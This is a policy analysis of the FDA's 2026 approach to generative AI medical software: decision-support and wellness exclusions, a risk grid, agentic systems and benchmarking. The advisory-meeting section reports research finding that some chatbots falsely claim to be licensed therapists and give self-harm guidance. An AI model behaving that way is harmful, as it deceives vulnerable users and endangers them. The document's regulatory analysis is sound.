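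The main change for decision support is in how the FDA treats software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still considers that such software fails criterion 3, but it no longer intends to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. For example, the FDA will not enforce them for a tool that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test, but it will regulate the same tool if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

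The difference can be narrow in radiology software. The new policy covers a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, if a professional reviews and finalizes the summary. The drafting tool that Nina Kottler presented to the FDA's advisers in 2024 resembles this description. A tool that analyzes the image to produce the findings remains a regulated device, and the chest X-ray products that Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary are developing fit that category.

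The single-recommendation policy is difficult to apply to an open-ended tool. The FDA's examples include software that gives one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. But a language model may give one diagnosis because it missed plausible alternatives, and its maker can't check in advance every case where this might happen.

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets out a wellness policy with two parts. Software that promotes general health without referring to disease falls outside the device definition. Software that links healthy habits to a lower risk of a chronic disease, or to living well with one, gets enforcement discretion if the link is well accepted. In both cases the product must be low risk, which rules out anything invasive.

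Wearables that estimate values such as blood pressure or glucose without piercing the skin can qualify under conditions the FDA added in January. The maker must validate any values that mimic clinical ones, and the product must not guide clinical action or replace an authorized device. It may suggest that a user see a professional about an unusual reading, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

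The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) concludes that the revision "somewhat expanded" the policy but left questions about generative AI open. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, call the January changes more measured than some had expected. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, similarly told MedTech Dive that the FDA had loosened some limits on wellness tools but had not changed how it regulates AI software that counts as a device.

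### Five products near the line

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. If it only documents what people said, it resembles record-keeping, and Innolitics reports that the FDA's discussion paper acknowledges that documentation agents may not be device functions. If the scribe also suggests a diagnosis, it comes closer to being regulated, because it must then meet the four criteria to avoid being a device. It would fail criterion 1 if it analyzed the sound of a patient's cough to diagnose bronchitis, which the FDA lists as a device function.

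Errors in plain documentation are harder to deal with. The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *Assessments related to medical equipment with generative AI conducted by FDA* repeats an FDA example in which a product that summarizes a consultation adds a diagnosis that nobody discussed. A false diagnosis in the record could mislead the next doctor, but such an error does not by itself give the product a diagnostic purpose.

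Dexcom's view that its glucose feature needed no submission depends on the wellness exclusion, and so on whether the feature's advice stays unrelated to disease. The sensor readings are a pattern under Criterion 1, but that criterion limits only the decision support exclusion. A suggestion to walk after dinner is probably unrelated to disease, but advice to a person with diabetes about medication would not be, and the FDA says that products whose outputs guide treatment decisions are not wellness products.

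The sensor is a further complication because it pierces the skin. The FDA denies low-risk wellness status to a glucose wearable with microneedles for that reason. Dexcom can argue that its sensor is already a regulated device and that the FDA should judge the advice as a separate software function. That seems reasonable, but the January guidance contains no example of generative advice based on an authorized sensor.

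A tool that answers clinicians' questions, such as OpenEvidence, is the strongest candidate for the decision support exclusion. If a doctor asks what the guidelines recommend for high blood pressure, the answer is reference information. But the doctor can also ask the same tool about a patient who may be having a stroke, and the FDA treats software for such urgent decisions as a device. The maker can state that the tool is not for emergencies. It is debatable how far this statement protects the maker if doctors routinely ignore it, and whether citations alone satisfy criterion 4.

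OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA issued the guidance. McCarty (2026) suggested in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that professional use could bring the company under FDA regulation. But advice to patients is more likely to be regulated, because the FDA reads the statute's decision support exclusion as covering only support for professionals. OpenAI's regulatory position therefore depends on what it intends the product to do.

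OpenAI's disclaimers about diagnosis and treatment weigh against classifying the product as a medical device. But OpenAI built and named the product for health, and in the tests by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the product recommended how urgently people should seek care. The FDA can consider advertising and design as well as disclaimers, so the case for treating at least some of the product's functions as devices is stronger than it would be for ordinary ChatGPT.

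Whether a therapy chatbot counts as a medical device depends mostly on its maker's claims. A product marketed to help treat an anxiety disorder is outside the wellness policy. Software that tracks sleep, work and exercise can stay within the policy even if its maker claims that these habits may help people live well with anxiety. Mondaq's *The AI Chatbot Is In* adds that a generative product falls under the FDA's authority if it substitutes for a mental health provider. The dispute is over products that are marketed only for stress relief but hold the same conversations a therapist would.

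### The November 2025 meeting

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed therapy chatbots on 6 November 2025. Michelle Tarver, the director of the device center, told members that the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices but no generative ones for mental health. The meeting covered devices meant to diagnose, treat or prevent psychiatric conditions. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative tools.

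The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical product that the agency asked the committee to consider. In the example, a doctor prescribes a therapy device built on a language model to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy. Members saw benefits, especially earlier access to care in places with few therapists, but they worried that the device would miss signs of self-harm or give unsafe advice.

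The FDA then asked the committee about versions of the device with progressively fewer safeguards. The first would be sold without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis, the second would diagnose and treat depression by itself, and the third would also cover several conditions related to sadness. The committee considered each version riskier than the last. Members said current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts, both of which independent diagnosis would require. They wanted even stronger evidence for patients aged 21 and under.

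Despite the chair's opening remark, speakers repeatedly discussed unregulated chatbots. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin said that many of these chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. Their research had found that language models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance, including help with self-harm. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described products that people use for mental health even though their makers market them for another purpose. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*, the FDA acknowledged in its report for the meeting that it does not regulate most AI mental health tools.

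Speakers disagreed about whether wellness tools can be clearly separated from mental health devices. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, a think tank, argued that the distinction is flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a support app called Ash, had argued earlier in the hearing that well-designed wellness products are low risk and that existing FDA policy already covers the main dangers. When a committee member asked how Ash separates wellness from treatment, Hull cited the app's repeated notices that it cannot diagnose and that users also need professional care.

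Tom Maddox, a committee member, said that reminders alone cannot overcome automation bias and that regulators may have to limit what these systems are allowed to do. The committee also asked for precise definitions that separate therapy from wellness, but the discussion paper the FDA published nine months later did not include them.

### The chatbots outside the consultation

One objection to the FDA's consultation is that it leaves out the products people already use most. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not companies market them for health. In 2025, the group's director, Sneha Dave, told the advisory committee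 that the FDA should regulate AI companions as medical devices.

Whether the FDA can regulate a product as a medical device depends on the product's intended use. People also consult search engines and encyclopedias about chest pain, and that does not make the companies behind them device makers. If being able to answer a medical question made software a device, almost every general-purpose model would be one, and the FDA would have to evaluate software that its makers offer mainly for writing emails or code.

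This account of the law is largely right, but the law leaves a perverse incentive. A company that builds a depression tool, tests it and claims that it works must meet the full device rules, while a company whose general chatbot has the same conversations can avoid them by disclaiming any medical purpose. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot and tested it in a randomized trial, urged the FDA to support purpose-built systems and warned against rigid rules tied to single diagnoses. Heavy requirements for purpose-built systems could push people toward general chatbots that nobody has tested as treatment.

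Some requests for wider coverage fit current law better than others. Agnew and Ong asked the FDA to act on deceptive claims of therapy, and a maker presenting its chatbot as a licensed therapist is fairly good evidence of a medical purpose. Covering companions that nobody markets for health would require abandoning intended use as the test or interpreting it much more broadly.

Others want the FDA to keep the current boundary. Hull asked the committee to confirm that generative wellness products can remain low risk and to avoid overly prescriptive new rules. Chase Chick, the head of Gray Sky AI, supported the existing guidance that wellness tools should not claim to diagnose or treat, but wanted a licensed clinician to supervise any AI product that gives health-related support.

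The uncertainty already affects what companies build. Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that developers are building tools for administrative work until the agency clarifies its requirements. UpDoc's maker went through FDA review, but few companies want to go first.

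## Placing a function on the risk grid

Once a developer knows that a function is a device, it has to judge how risky the function is. The FDA suggests using the risk grid. The horizontal axis shows what a function does and how independently. The vertical axis shows how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises from the lower left corner to the upper right. A riskier position could mean more testing before sale and closer monitoring afterwards, although Covington points out that the FDA doesn't describe how much scrutiny to expect in each region.

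### The two axes

The horizontal axis has four steps. The examples below come from the summary by Crowell & Moring.

| Step | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | The user, who decides what to do, if anything | A score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event |
| Informational, action-directing | The user, whom the function steers toward a particular action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
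| Action-taking, supervised | The software, under a health professional's supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders that a doctor oversees |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | The software alone | Prescribing a medication without a doctor |

The FDA explains the vertical axis mainly through contrasting examples. Innolitics reports that advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy sits low on the axis. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain sits high, as does advice on adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting insulin many people with diabetes take every day. The software only supplies information in all three cases, but a mistake about the cream will probably just prolong the itch, while too much basal insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar overnight.

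Actions also differ in risk. The FDA considers it less risky for software to prescribe antibiotics autonomously for confirmed strep throat than to start orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a patient with a stroke. With strep, a test has already settled the diagnosis, and the main remaining dangers, such as a penicillin allergy, are well known. The clot-dissolving drug can save brain tissue if a clot caused the stroke, but it can kill the patient if the cause was a bleed. Delay also does damage, so there is little time for anyone to check the decision.

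The law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes that a function that takes action does not automatically fall into the highest-risk category. Risk rises toward the upper right of the grid, but this rule doesn't rank every pair of functions. The strep prescriber is further right than a chatbot that advises on chest pain, but the chatbot is higher up, so a maker can't tell from the two axes alone which needs more evidence.

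### Comparison with ISO 14971

Device makers already rate risk under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. They list the ways a product could hurt someone, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, add controls where the risk is too high, and judge the risk that remains. Lenz considers the grid much the same approach. Its vertical axis is severity, and its horizontal axis stands in for probability because more autonomous functions get less oversight, which makes a wrong output more likely to cause harm.

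The match is only partial, because the probability of harm depends both on how often the software is wrong and on how likely the people around it are to fail to catch an error, and the horizontal axis covers only the second. Two versions of the chest-pain assistant, one wrong in 1 answer out of 20 and the other in 1 out of 2,000, would have the same position. This is defensible if the FDA uses the grid to decide how much evidence to request, because the evidence should reveal the error rate. Similarly, IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, requires a maker to assume that its software will fail when assigning it a safety class.

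The grid's vertical axis may mix the severity of harm with its probability. According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA is considering placing measurements, signal processing and laboratory-type tests higher on this axis because users often can't verify the basis for the result. But if a patient can't check a blood sugar reading, harm from a wrong reading becomes more likely, not more severe, and ISO 14971 would treat that as a change in probability. A maker could therefore have a higher severity rating on the grid than in its existing risk file for the same function, and would have to explain the difference to a reviewer.

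Covington compares the grid with the FDA's draft guidance on AI that companies use to support drug applications. In that draft, the FDA combines how much a model's output influences a decision with how serious a wrong decision would be. "Influence" arguably describes the grid's horizontal axis better than "activity", especially at the two informational steps, where the software only produces text or numbers.

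### What moves a function

The FDA treats the boundary between the two informational steps as a continuum. Hall Render reports that an output becomes more directive as it gets more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". For example, an app might tell a person with diabetes, "People with morning readings like yours usually take two more units." Many people would treat this as a dosing instruction, even though it isn't phrased as one.

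Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rating either, because the advice is still there. If the chest-pain assistant tells someone at two in the morning that the pain is probably indigestion and that they should talk to a doctor, that person has a reason to go back to bed, and the doctor will hear about the pain later, if at all. Crowell & Moring advises companies to check whether their outputs could count as action-directing, even if they market the product as purely informational.

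The FDA is also considering whether the same output carries more risk if it goes to a patient instead of a professional, or to a generalist instead of a specialist. A cardiologist can probably tell when a tool has wrongly suggested a rare heart rhythm disorder, while a family doctor who has never seen a case may accept the suggestion. But the family doctor also has the most to gain from a good tool. If the FDA rates tools for generalists as riskier and asks for more evidence, it could slow the products that would help most where specialists are scarce. The FDA would have to weigh that benefit separately because the grid measures only risk.

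This concern with whether users can check an output resembles the independent-review rule for decision support. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA notes the resemblance but adds that the two frameworks do not match exactly. Under the decision support rule, users' ability to check an output helps determine whether the software is a device, while on the grid it changes only the risk of software that is already a device.

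Conversations are harder to place than single outputs. A patient might first ask the chest-pain assistant what causes chest pain and get a list of conditions. The patient might then describe their own symptoms and, in a third message, ask whether care can wait until Monday. The first answer is general information, but the third directs an action. The FDA is considering whether to assess such a function across the realistic ways a conversation could go, in which case a harmless first answer would not keep the rating low.

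The maker then has to decide which courses are realistic before many real patients have used the product. It can simulate users, but in the Oxford trial simulated patients only weakly predicted where real people went wrong. It can also limit what the conversation can change, as UpDoc's fixed protocol does. That design probably makes a chat less likely to drift into new advice, but it handles fewer questions.

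### Where the chest-pain assistant belongs

The chest-pain assistant belongs at the action-directing step, because it tells patients whether to seek emergency care. Advice to stay at home is as directive as advice to call an ambulance. A wrong answer could be fatal, so the assistant belongs at or near the top of the vertical axis even before the FDA takes into account that its users are patients.

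Design changes could move the function on the grid. If the assistant called the ambulance itself, it would become an action-taking function. If it only listed the warning signs of a heart attack, each answer would be less directive, but the function would stay at the non-directive step only if it also declined to answer "Is that what I have?" Refusing to answer might make it less useful to a patient who is having a heart attack.

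The assistant also shows a weakness in the sequence of steps. A patient alone at home may act on its advice without anyone checking it, whereas a supervised function that drafts and places orders has a doctor there to stop a bad one. The supervised function may therefore have more oversight than the assistant, even though it is further right on the grid. The horizontal axis tracks oversight fairly well among functions for professionals, but much less well when some users are patients.

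### Harm in both directions

The FDA is considering two kinds of error for functions that decide how urgently someone needs care. Under-escalation means failing to send someone to care they need, and over-escalation means sending someone to care they don't need. Hall Render lists the harms of over-escalation as unnecessary care, pressure on resources, anxiety and, over time, reduced trust.

The number of people affected depends heavily on how rare emergencies are. Suppose the chest-pain assistant handles 10,000 chats, 2% of which are emergencies. Its sensitivity, the share of emergencies it sends to hospital, is 99%. Its specificity, the share of other patients it does not send, is 80%. The assistant misses 2 of the 200 emergencies and needlessly sends 20% of the other 9,800 patients, or 1,960 people, to hospital. The table compares this version with a more balanced one and with one that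 sends everybody.

| Version of the assistant | Missed emergencies | Needless trips to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 99% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 2 | 1,960 |
| 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 10 | 490 |
| Sends everyone | 0 | 9,800 |

The balanced version avoids 1,470 trips but misses eight more emergencies, or about 184 trips avoided for each additional miss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a trip does and how many of the missed patients would die or be disabled. The answer might differ between a hospital with a crowded emergency department and one with empty beds.

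A maker that considered only missed emergencies would choose the version that sends every patient to hospital. This version has perfect sensitivity but is useless, because its answer never depends on what the patient wrote. Over-escalation can also lead to missed emergencies later. With 99% sensitivity and 80% specificity, only about 1 in 11 of the patients sent to hospital has an emergency. A patient who has made two needless trips may ignore a third warning even if it is correct.

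These figures overstate the harm in some respects. They are calculated as if everyone follows the advice, and some of the 1,960 patients would have gone to hospital without it. Many of the trips also prove needless only afterwards, since doctors often need an electrocardiogram and a blood test to rule out a heart attack. To measure the harm the assistant adds, its maker would have to compare what patients do after using it with what the same patients would have done without it.

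A single position on the grid can't represent both errors. A missed heart attack is severe, while one needless trip usually does limited harm. If the maker rates the function by its worst error, the 1,960 needless trips don't affect its position. The grid can show that the assistant needs strong evidence, but the FDA would still have to set a separate limit for each error when it decides what counts as passing.

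### Agentic systems

Agentic systems carry out several steps on their own. Many of their uses in healthcare, such as coordinating care and contacting patients, may fall outside the FDA's authority. Other agentic systems could be devices, such as those that control another medical device or take clinically significant actions. The FDA asks how autonomy, tool use, human oversight and chains of related actions should affect the results a device must achieve, but it does not propose separate rules for agentic systems.

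Errors accumulate over several steps. If each step goes right 98% of the time and errors are independent, a ten-step task goes right only about 82% of the time. In practice errors are rarely independent, because an agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or an early mistake may spoil everything that follows. Suppose an agentic version of the chest-pain assistant opens the patient's record, reads the medication list, judges the urgency and books an appointment. If it opens the record of another patient with the same name, it can carry out every later step correctly and still give dangerous advice.

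Tools add risk in two ways. First, an agent relies on what its tools return, and its maker may not control those tools. If a drug interaction database fails to respond, the agent might wrongly treat the missing answer as "no interaction". Second, tools let an agent act. An agent connected to the hospital's ordering system can place an order before anybody has read its reasoning, while a chatbot without tools can only suggest one.

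Human checks are often the main protection against both problems, but the supervised step on the grid covers very different arrangements. One doctor may approve each order before the system sends it, while another gets a list of completed actions at the end of a shift. A doctor who sees only the final order may be unable to tell that the agent read the wrong record nine steps earlier, and automation bias makes a brief final approval even weaker protection. So the FDA would probably need to ask whether there is a supervisor, what the supervisor sees, and when.

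It would be sensible to place an agentic system by the most serious thing it can do before a person has a real chance to stop it. An agent that takes ten steps to schedule a routine eye exam would then rank well below software that takes one step to start a clot-dissolving drug. More steps would still justify more testing, because a long chain has more places to fail. Innolitics expects heavier scrutiny of multi-step autonomy but thinks a narrow, supervised agent could reach the market through the existing routes.

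### Criticisms of the grid

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed questions 1 to 4 at length in its letter of 19 October. Its members include device makers and foundation model developers, which would bear much of the cost of a high rating. It mainly complains that neither makers nor FDA reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. The Chamber accepts that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive, but notes that makers learn from this only what fails to lower a rating. It wants the FDA to develop positive criteria with industry, clinicians and standards bodies.

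The complaint is fair, because two makers could honestly disagree about whether "People with your symptoms often need urgent care" is information or a direction, and a reviewer would have no common standard for deciding between them. Other cases are clearer: "Chest pain with sweating can be a sign of a heart attack" is information, and "Call 911 now" is a direction. Worked examples, which the FDA already uses in its decision support guidance, would probably help more than a longer definition.

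The Chamber wants to keep the grid separate from classes I, II and III because Congress and existing regulations already determine a device's class, whether it has a predicate and which route it takes to market. Wilson Sonsini reads the separation as deliberate but thinks the grid still gives insight into how the FDA may classify these devices and where its enforcement discretion may end. Formally linking the grid to the classes would make the consequences of a function's position easier to predict, but it would also give legal force to a rough tool that the FDA hasn't shown is suited to that use.

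The Chamber also fears that a small difference in how a maker describes its device could lead to much heavier requirements. Makers might then design devices to fit a lower-burden category instead of addressing the risk. For instance, the maker of the chest-pain assistant could replace a clear instruction to call an ambulance with a vague paragraph about warning signs to make the device look less directive, which would leave the patient worse off. The FDA's focus on substance over wording reduces this incentive but probably doesn't remove it.

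The Chamber's requests for objective criteria and gradual requirements are hard to meet together, because the more precisely the FDA defines "action-directing", the sharper the boundary becomes. Some requirements can increase gradually, such as the number of test cases or how often clinicians review real outputs. Others can't, such as the requirement to run a prospective clinical study, which either applies or doesn't. The FDA could soften these unavoidable jumps by letting a maker whose product is near a boundary argue for the lighter requirement with evidence about that product.

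The sharpest disagreement is over functions for patients. The FDA considers these potentially riskier because patients may not recognize a wrong output, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The Chamber objects to presuming higher risk just because the user is a patient. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. It wants the vertical axis to reflect who reviews an output before anyone acts on it. But the horizontal axis already accounts for whether functions that take action are supervised, so the Chamber's approach could count the same reviewer twice for those functions.

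The FDA's outside advisers tended to support the agency's view when they judged the hypothetical therapy device riskier without a prescription, and the Oxford participants often missed right answers that a chatbot had given them. Yet the Chamber is right that a doctor's appointment can catch errors before they do harm. A reasonable compromise would be to rate functions for patients as higher risk unless the maker shows that a qualified person reviews the output before the patient acts. The Chamber's information-gathering tool could meet that condition, but the chest-pain assistant could not, because the patient has to decide what to do before seeing anyone.

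## Benchmarking the device before sale

The risk grid can show that the maker of the chest-pain assistant needs strong evidence, but not what the maker should test. To address this, the FDA is considering a competency-based approach, loosely modeled on how medicine evaluates and credentials clinicians. The maker would first benchmark the device outside the clinic, using defined, reusable tests and datasets. It would then confirm the results under clinical conditions and keep checking after sale. Crowell & Moring compares the benchmarking step to a doctor's board exam.

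### Why the FDA doubts exhaustive testing

Makers of older software test it on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. In a passage quoted by Eglovitch, the FDA writes that for generative devices the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient with chest pain produce more than a million combinations, and patients can describe each one in many ways. DHInsights compares the problem to medical training, where no school tests a student on every situation that could come up in a career.

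The FDA's doubt seems justified, mainly because a fair sample is hard to draw and the answers are hard to grade. The maker of the chest-pain assistant doesn't know before launch what patients will write, and it has to judge answers that have no single correct wording. The number of possible inputs alone doesn't explain the difficulty. The number of possible CT scans is also enormous, yet makers test scan-reading software on a few hundred or a few thousand. This works because they know roughly what scans hospitals produce and can draw a fair sample. The precision of the result depends on the size of that sample, not on how many scans could exist.

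The comparison with doctors also has a weakness, because an exam for a device has to test separately many abilities that examiners can take for granted in a person. Examiners can learn a lot about a doctor from a short exam because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain heart failure will almost certainly notice that a recorded weight of 700 kilograms is a typing error, but a language model may explain heart failure perfectly and still calculate a dose from that weight.

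The FDA would apply the exam to "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed" (quoted by Innolitics), not to the foundation model alone. Wilson Sonsini explains that prompts, retrieval, guardrails, workflow and the user interface can all affect performance, so a foundation model's score is unlikely to establish what a device built on it can do. For example, the model inside the chest-pain assistant might recognize a heart attack, but a guardrail against diagnosis could replace its warning with a general notice. The screen might also cut off a long answer before the instruction to call an ambulance.

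Makers also have little to test besides the device itself. In questions for its advisers in 2024, the FDA noted that information about a foundation model's training data may be limited. A maker that can't inspect those data can still observe what its own product does. The model developer's published scores can help makers choose a model, but they can't replace tests of the device.

### The ten elements

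The FDA lists ten elements that a benchmark could cover, and a maker would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The table follows Innolitics' summary. The failures are hypothetical examples for the chest-pain assistant.

| Element | What the test probes | What failure could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: recognizing emergencies | How quickly the device escalates as a case develops, and whether it escalates too little or too much | It keeps discussing heartburn after the patient mentions pain spreading down one arm |
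| Safety: staying in scope | Whether hostile prompts, emotional pressure or a long conversation can draw it outside its purpose, and whether it refuses proper requests | It advises on stopping a heart drug because the patient pleads, or refuses to discuss jaw pain |
| Safety: calibration and deferral | Whether its confidence fits the evidence, and whether it hands over to a clinician when it should | It states flatly that pain which worsens on pressing the chest can't come from the heart |
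| Proficiency: clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, reasons to avoid a treatment, special groups of patients | It suggests aspirin to someone who has reported an aspirin allergy |
| Proficiency: gathering information | Follow-up questions, a full list of possible causes, premature conclusions | It settles on a strained muscle without asking about breathlessness |
| Proficiency: numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values | It takes a blood pressure of "12 over 8", as people in some countries express 120 over 80, for a collapse |
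| Proficiency: communication | Reading level, empathy, coercive language, automation bias | It gives correct advice in terms that a frightened patient can't follow |
| Generalizability: robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, the order of facts, long conversations | It recommends an ambulance if sweating comes first in the message but not if it comes last |
| Generalizability: subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy | It misses more heart attacks among patients who write in limited English |
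| Agentic skills | Planning within safety limits, noticing tool errors, pausing for a person before an irreversible step | An agentic version cancels a cardiology appointment without asking anyone |

The last element would apply only to agentic systems. Several of the others guard against easy ways of passing. A device could resist every hostile prompt by refusing all requests, so the FDA also counts excessive refusal as a failure. The first element covers both too little and too much escalation, so an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would fail it.

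Calibration needs a similar safeguard. A device is well calibrated if the things it calls 90% likely turn out true about 90% of the time. Suppose 2% of the assistant's users have an emergency. An assistant that told every user "there is a 2% chance that this is an emergency" would be perfectly calibrated but useless. The test must also check whether the device gives higher probabilities to the patients who are having an emergency. Most devices will use words instead of percentages, so a maker would have to decide before testing how often something the device calls "very unlikely" can turn out to be true.

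Subgroup results matter because an average can hide a serious problem. If the assistant gives the right advice to only 70% of a group that makes up 5% of its users, but to 96% of everyone else, its overall score is still about 95%. To find the gap, the maker needs enough cases from the smaller group to score it separately, and the number of cases needed grows quickly once the test also covers age, dialect and literacy.

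Automation bias is an odd item to include in a test without users, because only a study with people can show whether they trust the device too much. A benchmark can still check whether the device's wording sounds more certain than the evidence allows.

### Repeated runs of the same case

A generative device can answer a case correctly once and get it wrong the next time, so the robustness element includes repeated runs. If a device has a 98% chance of answering a case correctly on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of being right on all ten runs is about 82%. In a test of 100 such cases, the average score would be 98%, but about 18 cases would have at least one wrong answer in ten runs.

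Another device could have the same average accuracy but always answer 98 of the 100 cases correctly and always get the other two wrong. All ten runs would then be correct in 98% of cases. A patient with a randomly chosen case faces the same 2% risk of a wrong answer from either device, but the remedies differ. The maker of the first device could run the model three times and use the majority answer, which would cut the error rate from 2% to about 0.1%. This would not help the second device, whose maker has to find and fix the two cases it gets wrong.

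Real devices probably fall between these patterns, because some cases are harder than others. If so, a device that averages 98% will pass all ten runs on more than 82% of cases. The maker can't calculate the exact share from the average and has to measure it.

Ten runs are also too few to show that the assistant handles any one dangerous case safely. If it gives the wrong advice on a case 2% of the time, ten runs have only an 18% chance of revealing the problem. The maker would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance. It can afford that many only if grading is cheap, which is one reason for the interest in automated graders.

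### Pass marks and rubrics

According to Innolitics, the FDA expects makers to set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance. Otherwise a maker could choose the most flattering measure after seeing the results. For example, a device that gets a case right only half the time has a 99.9% chance of getting it right at least once in ten runs, so measuring whether it solves a case within ten attempts would make it look nearly perfect.

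The criterion also determines how large the test must be. If the maker promises that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, it needs about 300 independent emergency cases without a single miss to support that claim with 95% confidence. Running the same 30 cases ten times also produces 300 answers, but this is much weaker evidence because the test still covers only 30 different cases.

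Open-ended answers need a scoring rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain and avoid. The FDA wants makers to base rubrics on clinical guidelines or have experts validate them. A rubric is especially useful for catching omissions. For example, a grader is more likely to notice a missing referral if the rubric includes "refers the patient to a cardiologist."

A rubric can mislead when all its points are added into one score. If the instruction to call an ambulance is worth 10 points out of 40, an answer that omits only this instruction still scores 75%, which may be the same score as an answer that includes it but lacks several minor details. For a device like the chest-pain assistant, it would make more sense to set a separate pass mark for the safety items, so that points for good communication can't make up for missing a heart attack.

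### Language models as graders

The adjudicators who grade the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the foundation model's developer. The FDA adds that this expectation would still apply "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (large language model). Innolitics reasonably takes this to mean that an independent, qualified LLM may grade a device.

At the November 2024 advisory meeting, FDA scientist Aldo Badano compared the available evaluation methods. According to the FDA's summary of his talk, expert evaluation is adaptable and clinically relevant but expensive and subjective. Automated evaluation needs careful oversight, partly because information can leak between models. His team was working on automated evaluation of AI-written radiology conclusions.

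Innolitics has argued for automated graders since 2024 and sells the service of building them. It suggests that people could grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports and a model trained on those grades could grade the rest. It proposed that engineers and radiologists audit the model's decisions against an acceptance rate above 95%, and that a second model check the first.

Requiring a grader to agree with experts 95% of the time is weak protection against rare errors. If 2% of a device's answers are dangerous, a grader that approves every answer will agree with the experts 98% of the time and catch none of the dangerous ones. The maker should instead report the share of dangerous answers that the grader catches and the share of good answers that it wrongly rejects.

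A human-marked sample can contain too few dangerous reports to measure the grader's catch rate precisely. With a 2% error rate, 1,000 reports contain only about 20 dangerous ones. If the grader catches 18 of these, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The maker can narrow this range by adding dangerous reports to the sample, as long as it doesn't treat the sample's error rate as the device's.

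Using several AI graders can reduce errors, but less so when the graders make the same mistakes. Innolitics used the majority decision of three AI graders for a benchmark of regulatory judgment that it published in July 2026. If each grader were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But language models learn from much of the same text, and may make the same mistake about a drug. Using graders from different developers reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

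### What medical benchmarks measure

The first well-known medical benchmarks for language models used licensing-exam questions. By 2024, the best models scored above 90% on MedQA, a widely used set of such questions. These tests are easy to grade because each question has one correct option. But each question also supplies all the relevant facts and requires one decision, which is rarely true of a patient's message to a chatbot.

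HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 simulated conversations between a model and a patient or health professional. 262 physicians wrote the rubrics for grading the replies. Each criterion that a reply meets adds or subtracts points, and the score is the total as a share of the maximum. The tested model writes only the last reply in each conversation, so HealthBench doesn't measure how well a model handles a conversation from the start.

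Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, grades the replies. To validate it, OpenAI had physicians judge whether sample replies met particular criteria, and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This is decent evidence that the grader works, but the physicians often disagreed, so matching them is a modest standard. If a device maker used the same setup for a product built on an OpenAI model, the testing would also fall short of the independence the FDA describes, because OpenAI would have supplied the model, the test and the grader.

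When HealthBench launched, OpenAI's o3 model had the highest score at 60%, while the older GPT-4o scored 32%. The best score on the 1,000 hardest cases was also 32% at launch, and GPT-5 raised it to 46% three months later. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures show fast progress but are of little use for judging the models a device maker would use in late 2026.

Newer benchmarks focus on specific dangers, and the results for 2026 models are mixed. Wu and colleagues counted models' harmful actions and omissions, which is relevant to the FDA's safety and knowledge elements. CARE-Bench, in which models usually failed to ask for missing facts, is relevant to gathering information. A single overall score would hide the difference between the two abilities.

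None of these benchmarks could serve as the exam for the chest-pain assistant. They test general models or other companies' products, and they contain too few chest-pain cases to tell whether a device misses 1% or 5% of heart attacks. A maker could borrow their methods and some of their cases, and write many more cases itself.

### How a benchmark can mislead

The FDA names three problems with public benchmarks. The first is contamination, when test questions end up in a model's training data. The model can then reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out. A device maker that can't see the training data can write new cases of similar difficulty and compare the scores. A much lower score on the new cases suggests contamination, although those cases may be harder.

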